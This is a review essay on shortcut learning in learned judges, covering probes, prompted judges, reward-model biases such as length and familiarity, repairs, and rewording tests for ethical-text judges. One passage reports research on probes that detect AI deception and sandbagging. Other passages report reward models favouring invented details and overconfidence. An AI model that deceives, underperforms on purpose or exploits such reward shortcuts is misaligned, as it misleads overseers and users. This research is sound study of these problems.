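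The shortcut's description length divided by the target's is below 1 when the shortcut is easier to extract. For the language model GPT-2, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 5.64 across ten tasks built around sentiment and toxicity, and the planted shortcut was the easier feature in only five of them. As the paper's title indicates, fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, also favoured whichever feature was easier to extract.

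*Sometimes less is more* (2026) calls the two factors availability and predictivity. Predictivity is the probability that a feature gives the right label, which for the builder's 12-word cutoff is 35/40, or 0.875. Availability is how easily a model can extract and use the feature, which is harder to measure. The paper mentions six proposed measures of simplicity, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary and the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature. Availability can outweigh predictivity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes experiments by Hermann and Lampinen in which image models relied more on a feature linearly related to the label than on a more predictive one with a nonlinear relationship.

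The number of labels also affects which rule is learned. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) treats learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels, which consists of a rule plus a list of corrections to its mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that describing the 12-word cutoff takes 10 bits and describing a test for soundness that gets every label right takes 60. A rule that is wrong 12.5% of the time needs about 0.54 bits of correction per label. For 40 labels, the cutoff and its corrections therefore take 10 + 21.7 = 31.7 bits, well below the 60 for soundness. The soundness test becomes the shorter description at 92 labels.

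This qualifies the earlier point about collecting more sentences in the same way. A larger collection has the same correlation between length and approval but contains more exceptions, and at some point the target has a shorter description than the length rule plus corrections for every exception. If there were no exceptions, the length rule would have the shorter description at any size. A real probe does not literally minimise description length, but the paper reports that its theory accurately predicted how models behaved on unfamiliar data in partly artificial datasets.

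### Sixteen examples in a prompt

Si and colleagues used even fewer examples than the builder. They prompted two versions of GPT-3, the plain language model davinci and text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions. Each prompt contained 16 labelled texts, eight per label, in which two features predicted the label equally well. It contained no instructions, and the labels were just "0" and "1". They tested each version on 1,200 texts where the two features predicted different labels, and averaged the results over three random sets of examples. The table gives the percentage of test texts on which each version gave the label predicted by the first feature named.

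| Features in competition | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment or length | 98.4 | 98.6 |
| Sentiment or final punctuation | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment or source of the review | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Toxicity or length | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| Toxicity or words in capitals | 32.4 | 48.8 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, or word overlap | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Answer to a question, or length of the passage | 37.8 | 74.6 |

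The models ignored length almost completely in favor of sentiment, which was the intended feature. The same preference could be a problem in a judge of ethical reasoning, because sentiment is close to pleasant tone, one of the suspected shortcuts. Toxicity is the closest feature in the table to a moral property, and neither model preferred it to length. The natural guess is that a model would also prefer tone to an ethical property, but Si and colleagues never tested sentiment against one.

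When the prompt explained what toxicity was and asked the model to judge it, text-davinci-002 followed toxicity over length 66.8% of the time, up from 45.9%. Replacing eight of the 16 examples with ones whose labels fit toxicity but not length raised the figure less, to 60.8%. The same instructions barely changed davinci's answers. Someone who prompts a judge can therefore try explaining what the labels are for, which is impossible with a linear probe because it receives only embeddings and labels.

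Strong preferences for one feature were hard to change. Si and colleagues also tried to make text-davinci-002 classify reviews by length, using eight examples in which sentiment gave the wrong label, but the model still followed sentiment on 76.1% of the test texts.

These experiments date from January 2023, and much more capable models have since replaced both versions. Even those two versions differed by more than 30 percentage points on some pairs of features, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a current model.

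### What a planted feature can show

Planting a feature gives good evidence about cause. The researcher decides which sentences contain "the", so if the judge's answers follow "the" on the test set, the reason is almost certainly the link the researcher put into the training data. Warstadt and colleagues strengthened this evidence by weakening the link and observing that the preference changed.

Experiments of this kind give no evidence about how often two features are linked in real collections of forty sentences, because the researchers made the features agree in every ambiguous example. Planted features are also easier to change in isolation than natural ones. Title case can be applied without changing anything else in a sentence, whereas shortening a rationalisation usually changes its vocabulary and often its tone. These experiments also can only test the shortcuts that someone thought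 of.

### Recognising horses without seeing one

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, studied shortcuts that occur naturally in photographs, so their results apply to text only by analogy. For each of 148 kinds of object, they fitted a linear probe to the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier, using 50 photographs that contained the object and 50 that did not. Every probe classified all 100 of its training photographs correctly.

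They then built a decoy for each probe. For horses, they ran the standard probe on more photographs without horses until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. They trained the decoy to separate these 50 photographs from ordinary photographs without horses, so its training set contained no horses. On new photographs, the decoys detected their objects with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The cosine similarity between a standard probe's weights and its decoy's averaged 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

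Some of that similarity comes from the method. The 50 mistakes are photographs that the first probe scored highly, so a probe trained to pick them out will tend to point the same way. The mistaken photographs might also share real features with horses, such as four legs and a mane, rather than just a field in the background. The 74% is harder to explain this way. It shows that a probe trained without any examples of its target can score nearly as well as a standard one, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to what a probe has learned.

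In a second test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the photographs' backgrounds with random images, and the standard probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%. Some of the drop may come from how odd an object looks on a random background. But accuracy fell only from 63.3% to 59.0% for probes that had learned from outlines of the objects, so the oddness can't account for most of it. The outlines showed which part of each photograph mattered. For text, the builder could try something similar by marking the words that give the reason, although the researchers didn't test that.

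A simpler probe, which takes the difference between the average positive and the average negative example, fell from 80.4% to 53.5%. It is accurate with very few examples, which makes it tempting when data are scarce, but its accuracy did not improve with more training data. If 99 of 100 positive examples share a shortcut, the one exception hardly changes the average.

The standard probes did pick up some of what they were meant to detect. When the researchers moved ResNet50's activations along the "dog" direction, the predicted probability of a given dog breed rose about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most unrelated categories. The builder could therefore realistically end up with a judge that mixes soundness with several shortcuts, which would be harder to notice than one that ignores soundness altogether.

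### The part of a probe that carries over

If a probe mixes useful and misleading directions, it might be possible to keep only the useful ones. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this with probes that detect deception from the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on role-playing scenarios and tested them on two datasets about insider trading and one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. They measured how often a probe ranks a random deceptive response above a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. The ordinary probe scored 0.874 on one insider-trading dataset, 0.706 on the other and 0.606 on sandbagging.

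The activations contained the information needed for a better probe. Yoo and Skapars took the 100 principal directions along which the training activations varied most and searched for the best subset, which had 8 to 15 directions depending on the dataset. They used labels from the new dataset to guide the search but set the probe's weights using only the original data. The score rose to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and to 0.832 on sandbagging, close to what a probe trained on the new data could achieve.

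A builder who has only the training data can't run that search. One substitute, choosing the directions that the original probe weighted most heavily, did only about as well as the ordinary probe. Another, choosing the same number of directions with the largest variance, worked only on the easy dataset.

Reading the examples helped. For each direction, a language model looked at the eight training responses at either end, described the difference and rated how well it would apply elsewhere. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated directions scored 0.881 on the harder insider-trading dataset, closing 78% of the gap to the guided search. On sandbagging it scored only 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. So the content of the training texts held clues about which directions would carry over, and the fitted weights did not reveal them. The experiment used one model and one training set, and Yoo and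 Skapars did not check whether the chosen directions affect the model's behaviour.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found useful directions without labelled examples of deception. They had Llama 3.2-3B answer questions in roles such as whistleblower and spin doctor, averaged its activations for each role, and kept the three directions along which the roles differed most. They then trained probes using only the activations' coordinates along those three directions, on ten datasets about deception or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) with between 84 and 599 training examples each. The smallest dataset is about twice the size of the builder's collection.

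These probes did better than probes on the full activations for most combinations of training and test datasets, but sometimes did worse when the training and test examples came from the same dataset. A builder who chose between the two by accuracy on held-out examples from the training dataset could therefore pick the probe that does worse on other datasets.

Using only three numbers per sentence also makes training accuracy more informative. By Cover's formula, a linear classifier on three numbers can fit only about one in 55 million of the possible ways to label forty sentences.

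### Whitening with many examples and with few

Yoo and Skapars' results suggest that variance is a poor guide to which directions are worth keeping, yet an ordinary probe favours directions with large variance. Whitening removes that advantage by equalising the variances. To measure the effect of whitening, Holstege and colleagues divided the test examples into groups by label and shortcut, then reported worst-group accuracy, which is the probe's lowest accuracy on any group.

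The gains were largest on images. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, waterbirds usually appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy there by 13.5 percentage points. It also significantly improved results on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the target and gender is the shortcut.

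The text benchmark was MultiNLI, which has 206,175 training pairs and the same three labels as SNLI. The shortcut is a negation word, such as "not", in the second sentence. About 76% of the second sentences with a negation word are contradictions, compared with a third of all pairs. Whitening made no significant difference with either language model tested. Adding whitening to NeuronTune, a method that removes suspicious coordinates, lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a large direction and may be necessary for the task. Their result is therefore weak evidence about length or tone, which could be larger directions and are less useful for judging soundness.

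In simulations with 1,000 examples, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy when there were fewer noise coordinates than examples, and it kept a large advantage when there were more. Plain whitening, which uses the variances as measured, did badly when the two numbers were about equal, because it magnified directions with almost no variance. The main experiments avoided this with an estimator that adjusts the measured variances.

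The builder has 40 examples and 768 coordinates. Holstege and colleagues' algebra covers this case if the labels are evenly split, as the builder's are, and the consequences for plain whitening are discouraging. It puts every pair of training sentences at the same distance from each other, so two near-paraphrases end up as far apart as two unrelated sentences. The fitted probe then gives every approved sentence a score of exactly +1 and every rejected one exactly −1. In the original coordinates its weights are

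$$w = X^\top (XX^\top)^{+}\, y$$

where the rows of $X$ are the embeddings, shifted to average zero, $y$ holds the labels, and the plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, which stands in for an ordinary inverse when none exists. These are the smallest weights that produce exactly those scores. The ordinary maximum-margin probe differs only in allowing scores beyond +1 and −1, so the pull towards small weights survives whitening, and with it the preference for large directions. If the ordinary probe already gives every training sentence a score of exactly 1 in the right direction, whitening changes nothing.

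In the simulations where the shortcut matches 90% of the labels, the target feature's share of the two features' combined contribution falls from about 98% in very large samples to about 9% with 40 examples and 768 coordinates. This happens because the probe can use noise to fit the four examples where the shortcut doesn't match the label.

One of the image experiments was close to the builder's scale and had a better outcome. Holstege and colleagues combined whitening with a method that fits probes to balanced samples, with equal numbers of every combination of label and shortcut. The rarest combination in the Waterbirds validation set has 13 photographs, so each sample could contain at most 52 different photographs. Whitening with the adjusted variances still improved worst-group accuracy. But balancing had already removed the correlation between background and label, and the image model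 had been fine-tuned on thousands of bird photographs. Only two of the builder's approved sentences are long, so balancing the collection by length in the same way would leave eight sentences.

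## What reward models trained on far more data prefer

Reward models trained with the usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, still have surface preferences, but often not the ones a judge trained on forty labels has. With only forty labels, the training method largely decides what the judge learns, and reward models are the best available test of whether more labels would remove the surface preferences. They learn from thousands to millions of comparisons, each recording which of two replies to a prompt someone preferred. The Bradley–Terry model applies the logistic function to the difference between the two replies' rewards, $r_1$ and $r_2$, so the probability that someone prefers the first reply is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$.

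### Length, in both directions

Reward models studied in 2023 strongly favoured long replies. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations between reward and length of 0.72 for a model trained on 19,600 comparisons of answers to general questions, 0.55 for one trained on 100,000 comparisons of technical answers, and 0.67 for one trained on 40,000 comparisons of conversations. Training turned a mild imbalance in the labels into a strong preference. In open datasets of this kind, the longer reply is preferred only 56–63% of the time, according to *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). The imbalance in the builder's few dozen examples is much larger and favours short sentences, with the 12-word cutoff matching 87.5% of the labels.

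Singhal and colleagues then used each reward model to train a language model by reinforcement learning. On general questions, the average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only replies of similar length, 2% of the improvement in reward remained for general questions, against 27% for conversations and 53% for technical answers. They also trained a model by rewarding replies only for approaching a target length. On general questions, this model beat the original 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the one trained with the reward model. Language models judged these comparisons in place of human raters, and they may favour length too. But the longest of eight replies from the original model won only 48% of the time, despite being even longer, so training on length must have changed something besides length.

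An obvious remedy was to balance the comparisons by length. On general questions, this lowered the correlation to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model had apparently learned little besides length from those comparisons. On conversations, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. One of the other remedies cut the correlation on general questions to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy.

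Liu and colleagues selected 26 million comparisons from a pool of 40 million to train Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of freely downloadable reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models and two others on school mathematics questions. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171) and a padded version of the right answer (477). A reward model that ignores length should choose the right answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the right answer is padded. An older model, built on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the right answer was concise but usually chose it when it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias and chose the right answer less often when it was padded.

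The builder's judge favours short texts, the reward models of 2023 favoured long ones, and some later models penalise padding. The direction of a length shortcut comes from the training data, and these cases give no reason to assume that learned judges generally favour simplicity. If the builder had taken the approved sentences from essays and the rejected ones from chat messages, the judge would probably have favoured long sentences.

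Fein and colleagues also found that the larger Llama-based Skywork model tended to give longer replies higher rewards on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, with a rank correlation of 0.267. The same model penalised padding in the mathematics test. Both results make sense if better replies tend to be longer and the model rewards whatever makes them better. Anyone who picks replies by this model's score will therefore tend to get longer ones. But the correlation doesn't establish whether length causes the higher scores, whether a preference came from the labels or from pretraining, or whether a judge trained on other data would favour longer or shorter replies.

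### Common words and pleasant words

The most direct evidence on familiarity comes from Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They repeated this with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest", then checked whether more frequent English words got higher rewards.

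The reward models mostly scored common words higher. The relationship between frequency and score was positive and statistically significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". But pleasant words also tend to be common, so Christian and colleagues repeated the analysis controlling for each word's emotional tone. The relationship was then positive and significant in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Much of the preference for common words on the two positive questions may therefore have been a preference for pleasant ones. The "worst" question is better evidence of a preference for frequency itself, because controlling for tone did not weaken the relationship.

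The counts don't tell us how large the effect is, and with thousands of words even a small one can be statistically significant. It clearly doesn't override everything else, since one model ranked "sonder", a word coined in 2012, among the best answers to the original question. One-word answers are also very different from sentences that give a reason. Still, a reward model is supposed to score how good an answer is, not how often people use the word. Christian and colleagues suggest that some of the pretrained model's preference for likely words carries over into the reward.

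### Text that a model finds probable

The other measure of familiarity is the probability that a language model gives a whole text. Researchers usually report it as perplexity, which is low when the text is predictable to the model. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found that GPT-4, used as a prompted judge rather than a reward model, favoured low-perplexity summaries more than experts did. GPT-4 also gave lower ratings to summaries of less predictable source documents, but the experts did not. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested favoured low-perplexity replies, several of them more strongly than people did.

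Later work found that predictability explains only part of what judges prefer. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), the correlation between a judge's preference and the difference in perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, and the judge leaned towards English over Chinese even when perplexity was equal. Nor does predictability fully explain why judges favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared only texts that each judge found highly predictable, and the judges still favoured their own on a coding benchmark. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), changing only the stated author of a text changed its score.

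Testing only finished models can't show whether training creates the preference for predictable text. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models from the pretrained stage through imitation of example answers to training on preferences. At every stage, each model compared 200 pairs of short stories written by the other family. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point stronger than the pretrained judge's. The estimate is rough because the study used only ten writing prompts, and an increase of about five points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. Training did make the judges more sensitive to the stories' length and order.

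The wording of the question also mattered a lot. All the judges could distinguish a story from a copy with its words scrambled when asked which was "better". But when asked which was "more creative", every trained judge failed this check, and one chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time.

Their method showed that short texts look unfamiliar merely because they are short. The first few tokens of any text are hard to predict because the model doesn't yet know the topic, and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average surprise down. One model's entire story was the word "Silence", which got a very high surprise score. Nik Khah and Bahreini fixed this by putting the writing prompt before each story and averaging over only the story's tokens. Without a correction like this, "Everyone had a nice day" could look less familiar than it is.

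Fein and colleagues measured something narrower in reward models. For a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, they took the average log-probability per byte under a language model $m$, written $s_m$, and subtracted the median of the same quantity across nine other language models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(x,y) - \operatorname{median}_{p \ne m}\, s_p(x,y)$$

A high value means the reply is more typical of $m$ than of the others. Over 4,800 replies, the correlation between this value and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, or roughly 1% of the variation in the replies' ranks. For some language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4–16% of the variation. Some of these correlations were positive and others were negative, so a reward model can score one language model's style lower and another's higher.

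The subtraction removes whatever makes a text probable under all the models, including the plain phrasing and common words that make "Everyone had a nice day" familiar. What remains is closer to a style of wording particular to one model. The small average is therefore weak evidence against a general preference for familiar text, and the larger individual figures are weak evidence for one.

### Labels that favour easy text

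A preference for familiar text could also already be present in the labels. Psychologists call the ease of taking something in "processing fluency". One idea is that this ease feels mildly pleasant and people can mistake the feeling for a merit of the text. Repetition may work in a similar way. Christian and colleagues compare their frequency result with the mere-exposure effect, in which people like things more as they encounter them more often. An annotator might therefore approve a plain sentence partly because it is easy to read, and mark down a sound argument because its subordinate clauses take effort to follow.

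More labels would not correct this bias. Suppose annotators choose the more familiar of two equally good replies 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model fits those choices by giving the familiar reply a bonus of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With ten times as many labels from the same people, the estimate of the bonus would be more precise, but the bonus would remain. The bias from the builder's habit of passing over short bad sentences would also persist with more data collected the same way, though it comes from which texts the builder collects rather than how people judge them.

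Zhang and colleagues (2025) called human labelers' preference for familiar text "typicality bias" and argued that it helps explain why trained chatbots produce less varied writing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) accepts this explanation and calls the bias a root cause.

The stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment complicate this account. Measured with the other family's pretrained model, one family's stories became 7–9% less surprising per token after training, and the other's became 24–25% less surprising. Nearly all of this change came with the imitation stage, before training had used any preference comparisons, so preference labels can't have caused it. The later preference stage did make the stories less surprising to each family's own final model, so the labels may have made a smaller contribution.

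Fluency remains a plausible hypothesis for the builder. None of this work measured whether people mark down sound ethical reasons because they are hard to read, and someone who carefully labels forty sentences might be less likely to do so than a crowdworker with hundreds to label.

### Searching for preferences nobody suspected

Researchers had to think of length and word frequency before they could test for them. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) built a search that doesn't need a list of features to test. A language model reads sampled replies with their rewards and proposes features that the high-scoring ones share. Another model rewrites replies to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible, and the average change in reward measures the reward model's preference for that feature. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the same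 pairs as a stand-in for human opinion. The search keeps features that raise the reward but make replies worse in Claude's judgement, generates variations on them and repeats.

The search was run on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. In the strangest result, the model often gave higher rewards to replies with three spaces between words. The search started with spelling mistakes because one sampled reply happened to contain a typo. Misspellings lowered the reward and repeated words lowered it more, but the next variation, extra spaces, raised it.

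A more worrying candidate, for questions about made-up events, was adding a short, unsourced quotation from a named official as evidence. In a broader test, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found that invented details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while Claude preferred the version with those details only about 16% of the time. Other candidates were more trivial, such as ending a reply about Python code with "Hope this helps!" The search produced 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics, and ten held up on new prompts.

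Some preferences appeared only for certain requests. Across a broad mix of prompts, the model favoured bold text but not lists. When users asked for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists too. An average over all prompts can therefore miss a preference that matters for one kind of text.

The search uses only the judge's scores, so a builder could run it on a judge trained on forty sentences. Two limitations would matter more for such a judge. The search is best at proposing features that some sampled texts have and others lack, so it can easily miss rare ones. It also needs a reliable reference judge. Claude's judgment that triple spaces are bad is uncontroversial, but its judgment of whether a broken promise was justified could itself depend on wording.

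### Repairs and what they cost

Three teams that recently tried to repair reward models tested their methods on the same benchmark, RM-Bench. It contains pairs of right and wrong replies, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold text. The right reply has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal comparisons, and the wrong reply has the richer style in Hard comparisons. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on all three. Wang, Donoway and Murfet's unrepaired model, trained on about 75,000 comparisons, scored 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where it chose the wrong reply more often than the right one.

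In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) change a reward model's internal activations without changing its parameters. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Using 500 pairs of replies with the same words, one formatted and one plain, they picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting and set them to zero. They also tried the method on politeness. Adding slightly polite phrases to the worse replies had cut one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the method raised it to 66.0%. This is limited but direct evidence that pleasant wording can mislead a judge trained on plenty of data.

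In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how giving each training comparison more weight would change the model's errors on the Easy, Normal and Hard sets. They solved for weights that should raise errors on Easy and lower them on Hard, then retrained the model. About 5% of the comparisons got negative weights, so they swapped the preferred and rejected replies in those. In a second version, they set separate targets for each subject area.

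*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares three ways to correct bias in reward models. The first subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each character. The second uses regression to estimate how reward varies with length, then removes that relationship. The third, the paper's own method, finds neurons whose activity tracks length, exclamation marks or other surface features, and holds them at their median values. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

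| Repair | Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting, one target per difficulty (Wang, Donoway and Murfet) | Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Reweighting, separate targets by subject (Wang, Donoway and Murfet) | Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| Removing ten formatting features (Sun and colleagues) | Average of six | −5.1 | −1.0 | +7.3 |
| Length penalty (Shinoda and colleagues) | FsfairX | −6.0 | +1.4 | +9.7 |
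| Regression on length (Shinoda and colleagues) | FsfairX | −28.8 | −1.6 | +30.3 |
| Holding selected neurons fixed (Shinoda and colleagues) | FsfairX | +0.5 | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Removing the shortcut should lower accuracy on Easy somewhat, because the shortcut was giving the model correct answers there for the wrong reason. The Normal column is a better guide to whether the model can still distinguish right replies from wrong ones. Most of these repairs lowered Normal accuracy only a little, but the regression overcorrected. It left FsfairX with 59.6% on Easy and 80.1% on Hard, which means the model now tended to score the plainer reply higher.

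Shinoda and colleagues present their neuron method as avoiding the usual trade-off. On FsfairX it did so mainly by changing very little, and on a second reward model it gained only 1.9 points on Hard. The method was more useful when they used the second reward model to label data for training a chatbot, where it raised the chatbot's length-adjusted win rate from 37.5% to 41.9%.

The reweighting result needs a caveat because RM-Bench supplied both the target and the main score. On RewardBench 2, which Wang, Donoway and Murfet also consulted when choosing settings, the first version lost 1.4 points and the second lost 4.3.

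### Taking a direction out of a probe

A cruder alternative to the sparse autoencoder is to average the difference between formatted and plain activations and subtract that average everywhere. When Sun and colleagues tried this, overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5% across the six models. They conclude that the average difference also contains information about content and needs to be separated into sparse features.

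Fein and colleagues' results suggest that the conclusion is too strong. They also start from an average difference, between padded and concise right answers, but they remove only as much of that direction $p$ as each reply contains. If $h$ is the list of activations in the last layer and $p$ has length 1, the repaired activations are $h - (p\cdot h)\,p$. This reduced the length effects in the mathematics test, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The two teams worked on different biases and layers, so the comparison isn't exact, but removing a single direction doesn't necessarily ruin a reward model.

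The same operation is very simple for the builder's probe. Removing $p$ from every embedding $e$ gives the score

$$w\cdot\big(e-(p\cdot e)\,p\big)+b = \big(w-(w\cdot p)\,p\big)\cdot e+b$$

so the builder only has to change the weights once. In the earlier two-feature example, removing the shortcut turns the weights (5, 1)/26 into (0, 1)/26, and both new sentences then get scores with the right sign. A real probe would be messier. The builder would have to estimate the length direction by padding sentences without changing their reasons, and the estimate might include part of whatever signal the probe has for soundness. Tone and familiarity would also remain.

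Fein and colleagues found one preference that this treatment did not fix. All five reward models sometimes favoured a wrong answer because the user had suggested it, even when they ranked the right answer first without the suggestion. Removing the direction for agreement could not reduce this tendency without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses.

### When length is a sign of quality

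Some of the preferences these repairs remove may be justified. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that a longer reply may be more informative, in which case rewarding it is correct.

In the reweighting experiment, the first version's worst result was on requests that sound risky but deserve an answer. Accuracy there fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the Easy comparisons and from 92.2% to 75.4% on the Normal ones. Style gives no help on the Normal comparisons, so the reweighting had done real damage. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of it to a small group of training comparisons in which the rejected reply was a short refusal and the longer reply was better because it answered the question. Reducing the weight of comparisons that favoured length had also weakened the training signal that harmless questions should get an answer. They responded by setting separate targets for each subject.

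A judge of ethical reasoning could have the same problem. The cyclist sentence needs its extra words to say what the narrator did and why. Adjusting the judge to favour longer sentences might help with this example, but it would also raise the score of the missing-money rationalisation. The builder needs a judge that gives credit for the reasons a sentence expresses, but not for extra words that add no reasons.

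### Pressure that moves to another feature

A repair that works on test data can still cause problems once someone trains a model against the repaired reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias can push training towards others. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, with and without a penalty on length. At the strongest penalty, average replies shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change.

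Their explanation is that features of replies are correlated. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reward $r$ is the sum of a reply's length and confidence, each scaled to have variance 1. Standard training limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets how strict that limit is. The ideal result of this training multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the two features follow a normal distribution with correlation $c$, and $\beta$ is 1, training raises average confidence by $1 + c$. The 1 comes from rewarding confidence directly, and the $c$ comes from rewarding length, which is correlated with confidence.

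Removing the reward for length changes the rise in confidence to 1. If confident replies tend to be shorter ($c = -0.5$), this repair doubles the rise from 0.5 to 1, although the weight on confidence stays the same. If confident replies tend to be longer ($c = 0.5$), it reduces the rise from 1.5 to 1. So the effect of a repair depends on the language model being trained as well as on the reward model.

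Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger version of this point. They construct four starting models for which the same repair gives identical results on a fixed test collection, even when the evaluator knows the true quality of every reply. After training, the repair succeeds cleanly in the first model, succeeds with a side effect in the second, shifts the bias to another feature in the third, and removes something useful in the fourth. Distinguishing these outcomes requires replies from the trained models and measurements of the other features as well as the corrected one. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to establish a clean success.

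There is some independent reason to expect length and confidence to be linked, since expressing doubt takes words and reward models tend to penalize it. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of right answers, accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6%. But the training experiment doesn't settle how much of the damage came from pressure moving to confidence, because a model may also give worse answers simply from having less room to write. Lamparth and colleagues also found no significant change in the tendency to give in to users, so substitution did not reach every feature they tracked.

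Choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts favours the judge's shortcut features, even if no model learns from the scores, whereas only scoring finished sentences does not. If the builder removed length from the probe and then used the probe to pick the best of a hundred drafts, familiarity and tone would still raise a draft's score. The winning draft might be longer than "Everyone had a nice day" but contain no more ethical reasoning.

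## Rewording tests on judges of ethical text

A builder can check whether a judge depends on wording by rewording a text and seeing whether the score changes. Researchers have run such tests on models that judge ethical text, and their results are closer to the builder's case than the work on chatbot reward models. Unlike the builder's judge, though, these models either learned from hundreds or thousands of examples or relied on a prompt.

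The tests use contrast pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in one chosen respect and are otherwise as alike as possible. A rewording pair changes the wording but keeps the moral facts, so the judge's score should stay the same. A fact-changing pair changes a morally relevant fact and keeps the wording close, so the score should change.

The cyclist sentence can be used for both. The builder could reword it as "I had promised to meet him, but I broke that promise because a cyclist who was injured needed my help, and I told him why". This version reports the same conduct in 25 words instead of 18, so a lower score would suggest that the judge penalises length. To change a fact, the builder could replace "needed help" with "looked funny". The sentence still has 18 words, but the reason for breaking the promise is now terrible. A judge that uses only length would give both 18-word versions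 the same score.

Passing only the rewording tests or only the fact-changing tests is weak evidence that a judge works. A judge that gives every text the same score passes every rewording test, and one whose scores change with any unusual word will pass some fact-changing tests by luck.

### Delphi and GPT-3

The best-known early moral judge was Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021. It gave verdicts such as "It's okay" on short descriptions of conduct. Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, says Delphi was trained on over 1.6 million labelled items.

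Delphi handled some fact-changing pairs well. Its verdict on killing a bear was "It's wrong", but killing a bear to save your child was okay and killing one to please your child was bad. Exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child was still wrong, so the phrase "to save your child" wasn't enough by itself for approval. The examples come from a figure Delphi's developers made to present the system, so they are evidence of how it performed at its best.

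Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) reprinted the figure in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a critique of the whole project. One of their objections is that Delphi judged snippets of text as stand-ins for situations, although a snippet often doesn't establish what happened. Delphi rated "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" as more acceptable than stabbing someone over a cheeseburger. The first phrase could mean that the cheeseburger was the weapon or that the victim was holding it. This ambiguity matters for any contrast pair, because nobody can check that a rewording keeps the moral facts if the original leaves them open.

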